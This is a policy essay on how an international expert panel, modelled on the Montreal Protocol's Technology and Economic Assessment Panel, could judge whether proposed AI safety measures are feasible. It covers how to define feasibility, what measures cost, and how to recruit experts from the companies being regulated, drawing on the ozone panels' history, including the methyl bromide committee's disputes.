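# How an international panel could judge whether proposed AI safety measures are feasible

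## The ozone panels and the AI measures to be judged

A feasibility panel for artificial intelligence would be an international group of experts who tell governments which proposed AI safety measures developers can meet, how soon, and at what cost. No such body exists, but there is a working precedent in environmental law. Since 1989, the countries that protect the ozone layer have kept standing panels of experts, one of which does this kind of work for industrial chemicals.

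### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the mid-1970s researchers proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, break up there and destroy ozone. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phase out CFCs and similar chemicals. Countries bound by the treaty, called parties, take binding decisions at a yearly Meeting of the Parties.

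The first targets were modest. Industrialised countries had to freeze and then halve their production and use of the five main CFCs by 2000, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. They also had to freeze three halons, which are chemicals for putting out fires. Developing countries got ten extra years for each step. Then the parties kept tightening. In London in 1990 they turned the halving into a full phase-out, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the dates forward. By 1997, as UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999) records, every listed ozone-depleting chemical had a phase-out date or a cap in every party. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, which hosts the treaty's staff.)

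Today the treaty covers nearly 100 ozone-depleting chemicals, plus 18 greenhouse gases that the parties added in 2016. It has 198 parties. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. A common fund, which had taken in nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, helps developing countries pay for the change.

### Article 6 and the three panels

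The tightening followed a set procedure. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* requires the parties to review their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, using "available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". At least a year before each review, the parties must convene panels of qualified experts, who have one year to report.

The drafters wrote this provision into a treaty that already had numbers in it because they suspected the numbers were wrong. Carvalho (1998), in *Technology Assessment for the Montreal Protocol*, explains that they thought the 1987 cuts might be too weak to save the ozone layer, and might also be much easier to achieve than industry believed or admitted. Atmospheric scientists could catch the first error, but catching the second required people who knew how to build products such as refrigerators.

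The parties endorsed four panels at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, and merged the technical and economic ones in 1990. Three remain:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel draws on hundreds of scientists and reports on the state of the ozone layer.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, mostly photobiologists and photochemists, reports on what ozone loss does to people, plants and animals.
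- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports on substitutes, on how much of each chemical countries still make and use, and on alternatives for uses that the parties have exempted from a ban.

TEAP's present terms of reference, which the parties adopted in 2012 in Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, set its size at about 18 to 22 members. The technical options committees below it do much of the detailed work. Each has about 20 members, many of them from industry, and its co-chairs sit on TEAP. Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* lists the five present committees, which cover foams; fire suppression; the pesticide methyl bromide; medical and chemical uses; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. The number of committees changes with the work, and there were seven in 1998.

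When the parties ask a specific question that needs a different mix of people, TEAP can set up a temporary task force of its own members, committee members and outsiders. A task force normally lasts no more than a year, and only the Meeting of the Parties can extend it. In all, the 1998 assessment of technology and economics involved 230 experts from 46 countries.

Under its terms of reference, TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", and it does not assess national plans or regulations. It supplies technical and economic information to the parties, who make the decisions, and it offers recommendations only when they specifically ask for them.

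A finding that an industry could stop using a chemical within four years is technical information, but it also puts pressure on any government that wants a later date to explain why. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone regime, makes roughly this point in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), an article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. He describes TEAP as careful never to usurp the parties' authority, but says it repeatedly had a strong influence on how fast they moved.

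### How large is the risk, and what can anyone do about it?

The first two panels do scientific assessment, which determines how large a risk is and where it comes from. TEAP does feasibility assessment, which determines what can be done, by when, and at what cost. People often confuse the two.

UNEP lists the panels' findings for 1990 to 1992 next to what the parties then decided. The science findings were that ozone was falling outside the tropics in both hemispheres, and that a lasting 10 per cent loss would come with a 26 per cent rise in non-melanoma skin cancer. These were alarming, but they didn't help a government judge whether its refrigerator factories could manage without CFCs. The technology findings did, because they showed that every sector had substitutes, enough to phase out CFCs almost completely between 1995 and 1997. The parties brought the phase-out dates forward at Copenhagen.

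For methyl bromide, the scientific findings came before the technology findings. Scientists identified it as a significant ozone depleter in the same 1990–92 period, and the parties responded with a freeze for developed countries, with exceptions. The technology findings of the next few years included alternatives for all uses except quarantine and pre-shipment treatment of goods. The parties then sped up the phase-out in developed countries and set a schedule for developing ones. This order suggests that the findings led to the decisions, but UNEP's list only places the events side by side and does not prove it.

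Feasibility assessments can also go badly wrong, and Parson gives two examples. In 1979 the Rand Corporation and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the United States could cut its CFC use. Rand concluded that the most it could cut, at any price, was 25 per cent, and the Academy committee put the limit at 50 per cent. Both limits proved too low within two decades. Both studies had drawn on industry surveys and interviews, and people who thought deeper cuts were possible lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the companies' claims.

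Parson also observes that assessing whether something is feasible can change the answer, whereas measuring the ozone hole does not change the hole. A committee of engineers who meet to work out whether a factory can stop using a solvent may find a new way to do it while they talk, and then tell their colleagues. Parson thinks that whether this happens should be one of the main tests of an assessment's success.

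The essay is advocacy: Parson wanted governments to copy TEAP for climate change. Its harsh criticism of how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessed ways to cut emissions dates from 2002. Parson also acknowledges that TEAP worked because it started just after the treaty had imposed 50 per cent cuts, when companies badly needed answers. No treaty puts AI developers under similar pressure today, so it is unclear how much of TEAP's success an AI panel could repeat.

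### The AI measures

Proposals for making advanced AI safer come in many forms. Three matter here.

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. One example is a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. This computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. A law might, for instance, require developers to notify a regulator of any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

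An evaluation requirement is a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release. For example, a government could require a developer to test, before release, whether a new model can break into computer networks without human help.

The ozone panels never considered these AI measures, so what follows is inference, but the split between assessing risk and assessing feasibility seems to carry over well enough. For the virus filter, the risk question is how much a chatbot would really help someone who wants to grow a virus. The feasibility questions are whether the filter withstands determined attempts to get round it, whether it also blocks a biology student's homework, and what it costs a small company to run. For the threshold, a feasibility panel would ask whether a regulator can check a developer's count of operations. For the evaluation requirement, it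 would ask whether a good enough test exists, who can run it, and how many weeks it adds to a release.

TEAP has mostly judged replacements, such as a new refrigerant that lets a manufacturer keep selling refrigerators. An AI safeguard is something a developer adds to a product, and nobody is proposing a substitute for the AI model itself. A compute threshold is a rule rather than a technology. A feasibility panel for AI would therefore spend a good part of its time judging whether regulators and companies can administer a rule.

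### The UN Scientific Panel on AI

An international panel on AI already exists. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel on AI) on 26 August 2025, through resolution A/RES/79/325. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. In March they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

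The resolution had passed by consensus, but the appointments went to a vote. Desmarais reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) that they were approved 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although two of its 40 members are American.

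The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum that receives the panel's work. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also describes how governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The next annual report will go to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

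This body might do some of a feasibility panel's job if it chooses to. Its task is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. One of the seven domains in the preliminary report is "management, governance & reliability", which would naturally include questions of feasibility. The panel may also write short briefs on topics of its own choosing, set up working groups and consult outside experts. Under these terms, it could take up the virus filter.

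Nothing obliges the panel to do so, either. A July 2025 draft of its mandate, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, describes the work as "synthesizing and analyzing existing research", and the UN now describes the panel in nearly the same words. There may be little published research on what many safeguards cost or how quickly companies could adopt them, and a panel that only synthesises research would then have little to say. The draft lets governments comment on the panel's work up to twice a year, but it gives them no way to commission findings, as the parties do from TEAP. TEAP's reports also feed into a review of binding controls, whereas the Global Dialogue has no regulatory powers. The warning about safeguards, for example, usefully alerts governments to a gap but doesn't identify which measures could close it, by what date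 or at whose expense.

### Has anyone proposed a TEAP for AI?

There are many proposals for international AI bodies, and several mention the ozone treaty, but apparently none includes the part of the treaty that judges feasibility.

The widest survey, Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions* (2023), sorts 49 proposals into seven models, from joint research laboratories to inspectorates. It lists the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel as one of the usual examples of the scientific consensus-building model. It also identifies 24 promising precedents that other writers have neglected, which include the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee but not TEAP.

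The closest proposal to a panel that judges feasibility is probably the Commission on Frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023), whose possible models include the IPCC and the ozone science panel. Its topics would include the effects of AI regulation on innovation and how to manage dangerous capabilities, so it would address some questions of feasibility, though that would not be its main purpose. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) also comes close, with a panel that would assess risks, forecast scenarios and "consider technical policy solutions". *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) calls for a body to inform policymakers and the public about AI safety. When the UN was designing its own panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN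 Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) supported a mandate to assess the "scientific, technical, and socio-economic opportunities and risks of AI", which is broad enough to include questions of cost but doesn't single them out.

Writers who look to treaties for lessons about AI tend to choose weapons treaties. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security arrangements, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls. When writers do mention the Montreal Protocol, they treat it as a general success story. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the treaty's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies and financial arrangements that brought in developing countries, and cautions that AI moves faster and involves more kinds of actors. TEAP did much of the work of identifying those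 alternative technologies.

Maas and Villalobos report an argument by Bak-Coleman and others that a scientific panel on digital technology would have a harder time than the IPCC because companies restrict access to the data. The problem is likely to be worse for a panel that judges feasibility, since most of the people who know what a safeguard costs to run, or how often it fails, work for the companies that would have to adopt it.

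## Defining what "feasible" means

The panel's members have to agree on what "feasible" means before they can assess any measure. Suppose governments ask whether AI companies could run the virus filter. One expert says yes, because it passed its laboratory tests. Another says no, because a small company could never afford it. They may agree on every fact but give different answers because they mean different things by "feasible".

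The panel has to decide what a safety measure must do and how well, whether a measure still in development counts, how to assess cost, and whose circumstances matter. The ozone panels had to make the same choices.

### How the ozone panels defined it

The first technology panel considered a cut in CFC use technically feasible if companies could switch to substitutes or other processes "without substantially affecting properties, performance and reliability of goods and services". This wording appears in UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), which combined the findings of the first four panels. The definition covers technical and environmental qualities but not cost, which a separate economic panel handled.

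The estimate of the possible cut may have come before the definition of technical feasibility. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (July 1989) put the cut at 95 to 98 per cent by 2000, but its summary of the technology review did not define the term. By November the summary included a definition, and the figure was "at least 95 per cent".

Under this definition a substitute could pass even if it was very expensive or unfinished. The 95 per cent figure relied partly on two families of replacement chemicals, HCFCs and HFCs, which do little or no damage to ozone. Manufacturers were still testing them, and final results were at least three years away. The panel assumed that the chemicals would prove environmentally acceptable and reach the market, and it stated that assumption next to the finding. That seems right, since governments could see what the figure depended on.

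The methyl bromide committee needed finer distinctions. Countries were asking to keep using the pesticide after its phase-out date, so the committee had to decide whether particular users had anything else to turn to. UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, from 2004, sets out its terms:

- An "alternative" is any practice or treatment that users can adopt in place of methyl bromide.
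- An "existing alternative" is one that people use now, or used in the past, in some regions.
- A "potential alternative" is one that researchers or companies are still investigating or developing.
- "Availability" depends mainly on whether users can get the alternative on the market in sufficient quantities, given the regulations that apply to them.

The bar for "existing" is low. Even a treatment that growers in one region tried years ago and then dropped would qualify. Availability therefore matters most. A pesticide that a country's regulators have not approved is unavailable there, however well it kills pests.

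Rules also blocked good substitutes for CFCs. The US Department of Defense used to require manufacturers to clean soldered electronics with one particular CFC. It later replaced this requirement with a performance standard, and *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, an IPCC text, describes the change as removing a major obstacle. Rules could block AI safety measures in a similar way, though this is an inference. For example, software that scans users' conversations for signs of misuse might work well but break a country's privacy law.

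The committee's list of cost factors included the difference in purchase price per area, mass or volume treated, new equipment, labour, and losses from longer building closures during fumigation. It also included differences in yield per hectare, crop quality and harvest time, and the percentage change in net revenue. The committee set no cut-off for these factors, such as a 10 per cent loss of revenue, above which an alternative would count as too expensive.

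The parties also did not impose one method of calculation. Under UNEP's *Decision Ex.I/4*, also from 2004, a country that based its argument on cost had to describe its own method, and TEAP then judged the request by that method while encouraging countries to adopt a common one. This respected local conditions, but it also let applicants choose the method by which they were judged. A feasibility panel for AI would do better to decide how it will measure cost before it judges any proposal, because that choice can change whether a proposal is found feasible.

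The ozone panels' 1989 synthesis estimated that the new chemicals would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. But UNEP's *Report of the Panel for Economic Assessment* (1989) found that, except in some foams, CFCs and halons made up only a small part of the consumer price of finished products. If the CFC in a refrigerator accounts for 1 per cent of its price (an invented figure), a chemical that costs five times as much raises the price by 4 per cent.

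### Who has to comply

In the 2004 decision, the parties recognised that feasible alternatives existed for most uses of methyl bromide, but noted that those alternatives were not always feasible in the circumstances of a particular request. Whether an alternative is feasible can therefore depend on the user.

*Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981), an early American study of CFCs, had found the same thing among companies. It estimated that a cap on US production would cost the economy $275 million if industries and consumers adapted early and up to $342 million if they adapted slowly. Most companies that used CFCs would cope, but some makers of foam packaging might go out of business if higher prices drove their customers to other materials, and up to 2,000 people could lose their jobs. The cap would also shift wealth away from CFC users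 and their customers, by amounts up to 12 times larger than the cost to the economy. A panel that reported only the national cost would have left out most of what the companies cared about.

The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose a required safety test costs $5 million per model, and each company releases one model a year. The test would take 1 per cent of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million a year, and 25 per cent at one that brings in $20 million. If both companies normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the test would cut the large company's profit by a tenth and turn the small company's $2 million profit into a $3 million loss.

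The test is equally good and costs the same in both cases, but whether it is feasible depends on who has to buy it. It also depends on how governments write the rule, since they could exempt small companies or pay a public laboratory to run the test. By contrast, a filter that checks every answer uses more computing power as more people use the chatbot, so its running cost would grow roughly in line with the business.

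Feasibility also varies between countries. The 1989 economic panel found that the costs of giving up CFCs varied greatly with a country's stage of development and the size of its CFC industry. For AI, feasibility might depend on whether a country has anyone who can run a demanding test, or whether its companies would have to send their models abroad.

### Why the answer changes over time

The limits on feasible cuts that Rand and the National Academy of Sciences committee set in 1979, 25 and 50 per cent, proved too low. Ten years later the first technology panel found a cut of at least 95 per cent feasible worldwide by 2000. Parson reported in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the ozone treaty had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent in 15 years. His figure covers more chemicals and countries than the two studies did, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in coverage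 does not explain so wide a gap.

The studies' estimates were low partly because they relied on industry for information. They were also low because the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which removed the one large use that was easy to replace, and Rand's study covered only the remaining uses.

Rabin's *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* explains that Rand also relied on existing technology when it considered which technical standards a regulator could impose. Under those standards, some of the most important uses of CFCs, including car air conditioners and building insulation, would not be controlled at all. Rand expected CFC use to grow by about 7 per cent a year, and concluded that adopting every feasible standard would slow this growth but not stop it.

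This may have been a fair description of 1980. The mistake was to treat it as a limit on what could ever be done (in Parson's summary, "at any price").

Later Rand studies show how much depended on the definition. *Flexible Urethane Foams and Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz and Quinn, 1980) described capturing and reusing CFCs in foam manufacturing as apparently technically feasible but "essentially unproven". An expert who wanted proof would have rejected that option, though it could have cut those emissions by about half. *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole and colleagues, 1982) examined about 100 ways to reduce emissions and found nine that the country could apparently adopt without serious economic harm. The number of feasible options was therefore between nine and about 100, depending on how much proof and how much cost a reader would accept.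 Rand revised its price and cost figures again in *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions* (Camm, Quinn and colleagues, 1986).

The 1989 economic panel had learned this lesson and warned that an analysis based only on current knowledge might overestimate the costs and underestimate the possible cuts, because new options were appearing so quickly. It also noted that costs depend on speed. A cut that is cheap over ten years may be expensive over three, because a company that has to give up CFCs too fast must scrap equipment that still works.

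Parson's point that assessing feasibility can change what is feasible also applies here. He describes how TEAP's working groups brought together more expertise on a single use of CFCs than even the largest companies had, with legal protection from antitrust rules. Companies stayed ahead of the legal requirements, and TEAP's estimates of what was feasible usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. TEAP's experts were partly forecasting progress that they helped to bring about.

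The wider evidence is mixed on whether a panel should assume that measures will cost less than they first appear to. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts with results for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for six. Forecasts were often too high because the rule reduced pollution or hazards less than expected. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) argues that patterns like this do not necessarily show bias in the estimates.

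A technically possible measure can still be expensive. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* forecast that the phase-out would cost the United States $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade in refrigeration and air conditioning alone. The figure deserves caution because the institute campaigns against regulation and made the forecast before production ended. But a finding that the phase-out was technically feasible would not have refuted it.

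A feasible measure can also become infeasible. The 2004 decision on methyl bromide allowed for cases in which regulators withdraw approval for a working alternative. This may happen more often with AI safeguards, since a filter that works today could fail once someone publishes a way round it. A feasibility panel would therefore need to date each finding and say when it will review it. The ozone treaty's four-year reviews would probably be too slow.

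### The objection that AI safeguards are not substitutes

A common argument against using the ozone treaty as a model is that ozone was an unusually easy problem. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) makes this argument about climate change. Ending the use of ozone-depleting chemicals brought large benefits for its cost, mainly because substitutes existed or were likely, and rich countries could in effect pay poorer ones not to build new industries around the old chemicals.

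The objection goes further for AI. A manufacturer could replace a CFC with something that did the same job, and everyone could tell whether a refrigerator still kept food cold. An AI safeguard is an addition rather than a replacement, and people may disagree about how to tell whether it works.

The part about substitutes is weaker than it sounds, because the 1989 technology panel was already judging changes to how people worked as well as replacement chemicals. It expected HCFCs to take up to 30 per cent of the CFC market by 2000 and HFCs another 10 per cent, with different products and processes replacing the remaining 60 per cent. The panel found no universal substitute for CFC solvents, and the options included washing with water and using processes that needed no solvent.

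Halons, the fire-fighting chemicals, are the closest parallel to the AI case. The panel found no substitute chemical with equivalent characteristics, but it did find other protections, such as carbon dioxide systems, sprinklers, smoke and heat detection, fire-resistant enclosures and better construction. The question was whether enough of these together would make a building safe. AI developers who combine several imperfect safeguards face much the same question.

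The experts on the first panel could not agree on the answer. Most thought that conservation and these other protections would allow a complete phase-out by 2005. Some thought users could manage at most a 60 per cent cut within five years, with a full phase-out possible only if new chemicals appeared. Others considered any timetable premature. This is the ozone case that most resembles AI safeguards, so the panel's disagreement is a reason for modest expectations.

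The part of the objection about measuring success is much harder to answer. People who want to misuse an AI model study its safeguards and look for gaps, whereas a sprinkler system has no adversary. Whether a filter "works" depends on how skilled the attackers are, how long they have and how many failures are tolerable. An AI panel cannot look these up the way a refrigeration engineer can look up the temperature at which food keeps.

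Someone therefore has to set the required level of protection before the panel starts. How much risk to accept is a policy question, so if the panel followed TEAP's rule against recommending policy, governments would have to decide. If they had not, the panel could report results for several levels. The July 1989 draft did something like this for halons. It warned that after a cut of 60 to 80 per cent, governments might have to choose between keeping halons for the most essential uses, which would harm ozone, and ending their use entirely, which would increase the risk of fire.

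### Four questions for AI measures

A working definition for AI should keep these issues apart. To judge whether a measure is feasible, the panel would answer four questions:

1. Does it work? A measure is technically feasible if tests have shown that it does the required job, to the level governments have set, under the conditions in which developers would use it.
2. Can it be done now? Developers must be able to obtain the measure, use it legally and find people to run it. If they can't yet, the panel gives a date and lists what has to happen first.
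3. At what cost? The panel states its measure, such as a share of annual revenue, and includes delays and lost usefulness as well as money spent.
4. For whom? The panel answers separately for each group that would have to comply. A measure is economically feasible for a group that can afford it by the stated measure of cost.

This definition is stricter than the 1989 one, because a safeguard still in testing would not yet count as technically feasible. The panel could report such a safeguard as promising, as the ozone experts did with HCFCs, provided it kept the two categories separate.

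This table shows what the answers might be for the virus filter. All the figures are invented, including the filter's cost of $1 million a year to build and maintain. The last column covers developers who publish their model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and run it.

| Question | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 million in revenue | Developer that publishes its weights |
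|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Yes, at the required level | Yes, at the required level | No, because users can run the model without the filter |
| Can it be done now? | Yes, within three months | In about a year, after hiring specialists | No, it needs a different safeguard |
| At what cost? | 0.2 per cent of revenue | 5 per cent of revenue | Not applicable |

A single verdict of "feasible" or "infeasible" would be wrong for at least one of these developers. The panel can report that the filter would take 5 per cent of a small company's revenue, but governments have to decide whether that is too much, because the answer depends on how badly they want the filter.

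## Recruiting experts from regulated companies

To judge the virus filter, a panel needs to know what it costs to run, how often it fails and how many harmless questions it blocks. Most people who know these things work for the companies that would have to install the filter, and those companies have little reason to lend them out. In his essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Edward Parson counts the time of first-rank experts among a company's most valuable competitive assets. No company wants its experts to spend that time helping regulators restrict it.

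Companies sometimes take part, usually when staying away looks politically risky. Parson finds that their advice then tends to be either too vague to use or a defence of the status quo that presents every change as costly, difficult or futile. Leaving the companies out doesn't work well either, because nobody else can rebut their claims.

### How the ozone panels recruited

The organisers of the first technology panel quickly decided that private companies had most of the knowledge they needed. They had set up the panel somewhat hastily in late 1988, with little political oversight, so they could choose its members themselves. They divided the work by use, with separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams, aerosols and other uses. An engineer could join the solvents group to discuss how to clean circuit boards without needing a view on atmospheric chemistry.

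Most members came from companies that used the chemicals rather than companies that made them. A refrigerator manufacturer needs a chemical that cools but has little reason to care which one, whereas a CFC producer loses sales when its customers switch. Falkner (2005) argues that the user industries became more important once governments began to carry out the treaty, and that the users' plans for switching and the producers' technical solutions shaped the pattern and speed of the phase-out.

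TEAP's *April 1997 Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (1997) lists who paid the panel's members. Mohinder Malik, who co-chaired the solvents committee, was a manager at the airline Lufthansa, which covered his salary and travel. Hitachi paid the wages of a Japanese member, Yuichi Fujimoto. José Pons Pons, a co-chair of the aerosols committee, was president of a spray company in Venezuela. According to TEAP's history of the panel (2007), 47 per cent of everyone who had contributed since 1989 came from industry, 23 per cent from government and 9 per cent from universities.

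Without the groups' antitrust protection, lawyers at competing companies would probably have kept their engineers at home.

In a contentious decision, the organisers at first excluded the companies that made CFCs, which negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction. According to Parson, the organisers reversed the ban in 1990, after the first assessment. But according to another account, the ban covered only the overseeing panel, and producers could sit on the committees below it all along.

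TEAP's history supports Parson on the scope of the ban: in 1989 and 1990, CFC producers could join neither the panel nor its committees. This is probably right, because Stephen Andersen, who helped compile the history, had co-chaired the panel since 1989, although he and his colleagues wrote it 18 years later. The date the ban ended is less certain, because the history says only that producers received invitations "later", once their companies supported further phase-outs and had turned to alternatives. The two accounts are consistent if the organisers lifted the ban in 1990 and the producers joined soon afterwards.

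By then the large CFC producers had other products to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont, the world's dominant producer, followed its economic interests. International regulation offered DuPont and a few others new and more profitable markets when CFCs were becoming less profitable. An employee of such a company could tell a committee, without harming his employer, that users no longer needed CFCs.

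### Why companies took part

According to Parson, companies first took part because they needed help meeting the treaty's 50 per cent cuts and the deeper ones that many people were calling for. An electronics company had to stop using its solvent and might not know how. By sending one engineer to a committee, it got help from the best engineers in the field.

Companies also learned which uses were proving hard to change and what other firms were trying, and could work out where new products would sell. The engineers had a rare chance to work closely with people at rival companies and impress them. According to TEAP, members were soon in demand as national advisers and conference speakers.

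Some members could act on what they learned. Gary Taylor, who co-chaired the committee on halons, also chaired fire-protection organisations that could approve replacements and stop the use of halons in tests and training.

Employers and sponsors bore most of the cost. TEAP estimated in 2007 that its reports took more than 4,000 days of expert time a year, which it valued at $500 a day. Including travel, it valued the total contribution at $2.6 million. A leading AI engineer costs an employer far more than $500 a day, so an AI panel would be asking companies for a larger contribution.

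From this record, Parson draws three conditions for success:

1. The problem is hard enough, and narrow enough, that a team from several organisations can solve it much better than one company can.
2. The members know enough about each other's work to spot a weak claim, and have different enough commercial interests to want to challenge it.
3. The members gain enough from the work to take it seriously, but no single finding matters so much to them that they spend their time manoeuvring.

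Under the second condition, members check each other's claims. Companies selling alternatives to CFCs all wanted a fast phase-out, but they served alongside CFC users who would have had to pay for one that came too fast. Experts who favoured one replacement also had to defend it against experts who favoured another.

The committee on methyl bromide is a useful test of these conditions, because it worked under the same treaty and panel but was much less successful.

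### The methyl bromide committee

In 1994 this committee had 65 members, more than three times as many as a typical committee today. They included producers of methyl bromide who had no plans to sell a substitute. Jonathan Banks, an Australian scientist who co-chaired the committee, later pointed out that these producers had no business interest in alternatives because they didn't make any.

According to Parson's history of the ozone regime, the manufacturers and many users then fought for a report that said there were no alternatives. Members widely accused each other of bad faith, and manufacturers and users attacked the report when it came out. The panel's leaders said they had expected this kind of obstruction from CFC producers in 1989, but never met it from those producers once they were members.

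Some members who wanted looser controls also kept disputing the science of ozone depletion, though assessing it was another panel's job. TEAP complained that this discouraged companies from investing in alternatives.

The report was vague about how fast countries could cut methyl bromide, which was the point that mattered most to governments. According to GAO's *The Phaseout of Methyl Bromide in the United States* (1995), a study by US congressional investigators, the committee had found technically feasible alternatives for over 90 per cent of uses, though some were still in development. But members' estimates of the possible cut by 2001 ranged from a few per cent to 100 per cent.

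When the committee reported, the treaty froze methyl bromide production at 1991 levels but did not require a phase-out. A producer could reasonably hope to prevent a phase-out, and a finding that no alternatives existed would have helped. This fits Parson's observation that assessments fail when participants believe they can block further controls.

In 1997 some members accused officials of pushing the committee the other way. *UNEP accused of falsifying Methyl Bromide Data* (Pearce, 1997) reported that 22 of them had complained to UNEP that someone had rewritten their draft without their consent. They said the new version would support a 75 per cent cut by 2001, which they had never agreed to. Colin Smith of the pest-control company Rentokil resigned and blamed pressure from the United States, whose own ban on methyl bromide was already set to start in 2001. Banks admitted that parts of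 the report had changed but denied deceiving anyone. He said he was "horrified and disgusted" by the political pressure from defenders of the industry.

The protesters included a scientist from a British government laboratory and an official from the US Department of Agriculture, so the dispute was not simply between companies and everyone else. In 2007 TEAP wrote that it had found its code of conduct harder to enforce on government employees and their consultants than on people from industry.

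TEAP had decided to shrink the committee before the protest became public. In its April 1997 plan, TEAP said the committee had too many members, too much duplicated expertise and too few people from developing countries. It limited every committee to 20 to 35 members. The co-chairs were to bring in more knowledge of alternatives and choose people who could present the full range of views "without instructions of their employers or governments". The plan contains no test of whether members' companies sold alternatives, though by some accounts TEAP had proposed one. In a later review, UNEP urged the committee to publish an up-to-date matrix of the skills its members had and those it still needed.

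The committee was too large, included producers with nothing else to sell, and worked without a phase-out date. Because it had all three faults at once, it is hard to say which did the most damage. Size probably did the least, since a committee of twenty people with the same interests would have had the same fight. The parties never again barred a chemical's producers from the committees.

### Who would fill these roles in AI?

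No AI panel has tried to recruit this way, so what follows is inference. The comparison with ozone is also imperfect, because the companies under most pressure there were users of the chemicals. A rule on AI safeguards would mostly bind developers, which are closer to CFC producers because they make the product that creates the risk.

Leading AI developers also build many of the safeguards, so a panel could not exclude them the way the ozone panel excluded CFC producers in 1989. Companies that used CFCs, such as refrigerator manufacturers, could redesign their products around another chemical, but a hospital that pays for a chatbot would not know how to build a filter into it.

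Small developers, and software companies that build products on other firms' models, are the most similar to the CFC users. They might face a rule they could not meet alone, which would give them the same reason to join the panel as the electronics company that used a CFC solvent. Banks and hospitals are less similar because they would rarely have to build a safeguard. But a hospital would notice if a filter blocked a doctor's question about an infection, and neither banks nor hospitals have much stake in which company's filter is adopted.

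Like the companies that sold alternatives to CFCs, safety vendors and cloud companies might gain from a strict rule. Vendors sell filters and tests, and cloud companies, which run other firms' models on their computers, could sell one filter to all of those firms. However, the interests of both groups may be closer to those of model developers than they appear from a membership list. Some large cloud companies also develop their own models, and a vendor may depend on two or three developers for most of its income, which would make it reluctant to tell a committee that its best customer's safeguards are poor.

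The wording of the question governments ask partly affects which companies will obstruct the panel's work. Developers that publish their models' weights could end up in the position of the methyl bromide producers if governments ask whether every developer can install a filter. Users can remove the filter from these models, so the companies would have no solution to offer and a strong reason to oppose the requirement. If governments instead ask how developers can stop a model from helping someone grow a virus, the same companies might propose removing dangerous material from the training data.

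The virus filter is a fairly good fit for Parson's condition that the problem be hard and narrow, whereas "making AI safe" would be far too broad for one working group. The filter needs people who understand viruses, people who know how attackers get around filters, and people who have run a filter for millions of users. A trick that defeats one company's filter may also defeat another's, so companies could learn from each other's failures.

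The condition about motives fits AI least well. Some laws already require developers of the largest models to assess or report risks, but no treaty gives them a deadline like the one CFC users faced. If developers expect no international rule, or expect to stop one, they may well send lobbyists, as the methyl bromide case suggests. Parson, writing about climate change, thought that even modest rules could get managers' attention and that large companies also respond to rules they expect. Governments would probably do best to adopt a small binding duty with a deadline before asking companies for experts.

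### Rivalry and strategic stakes

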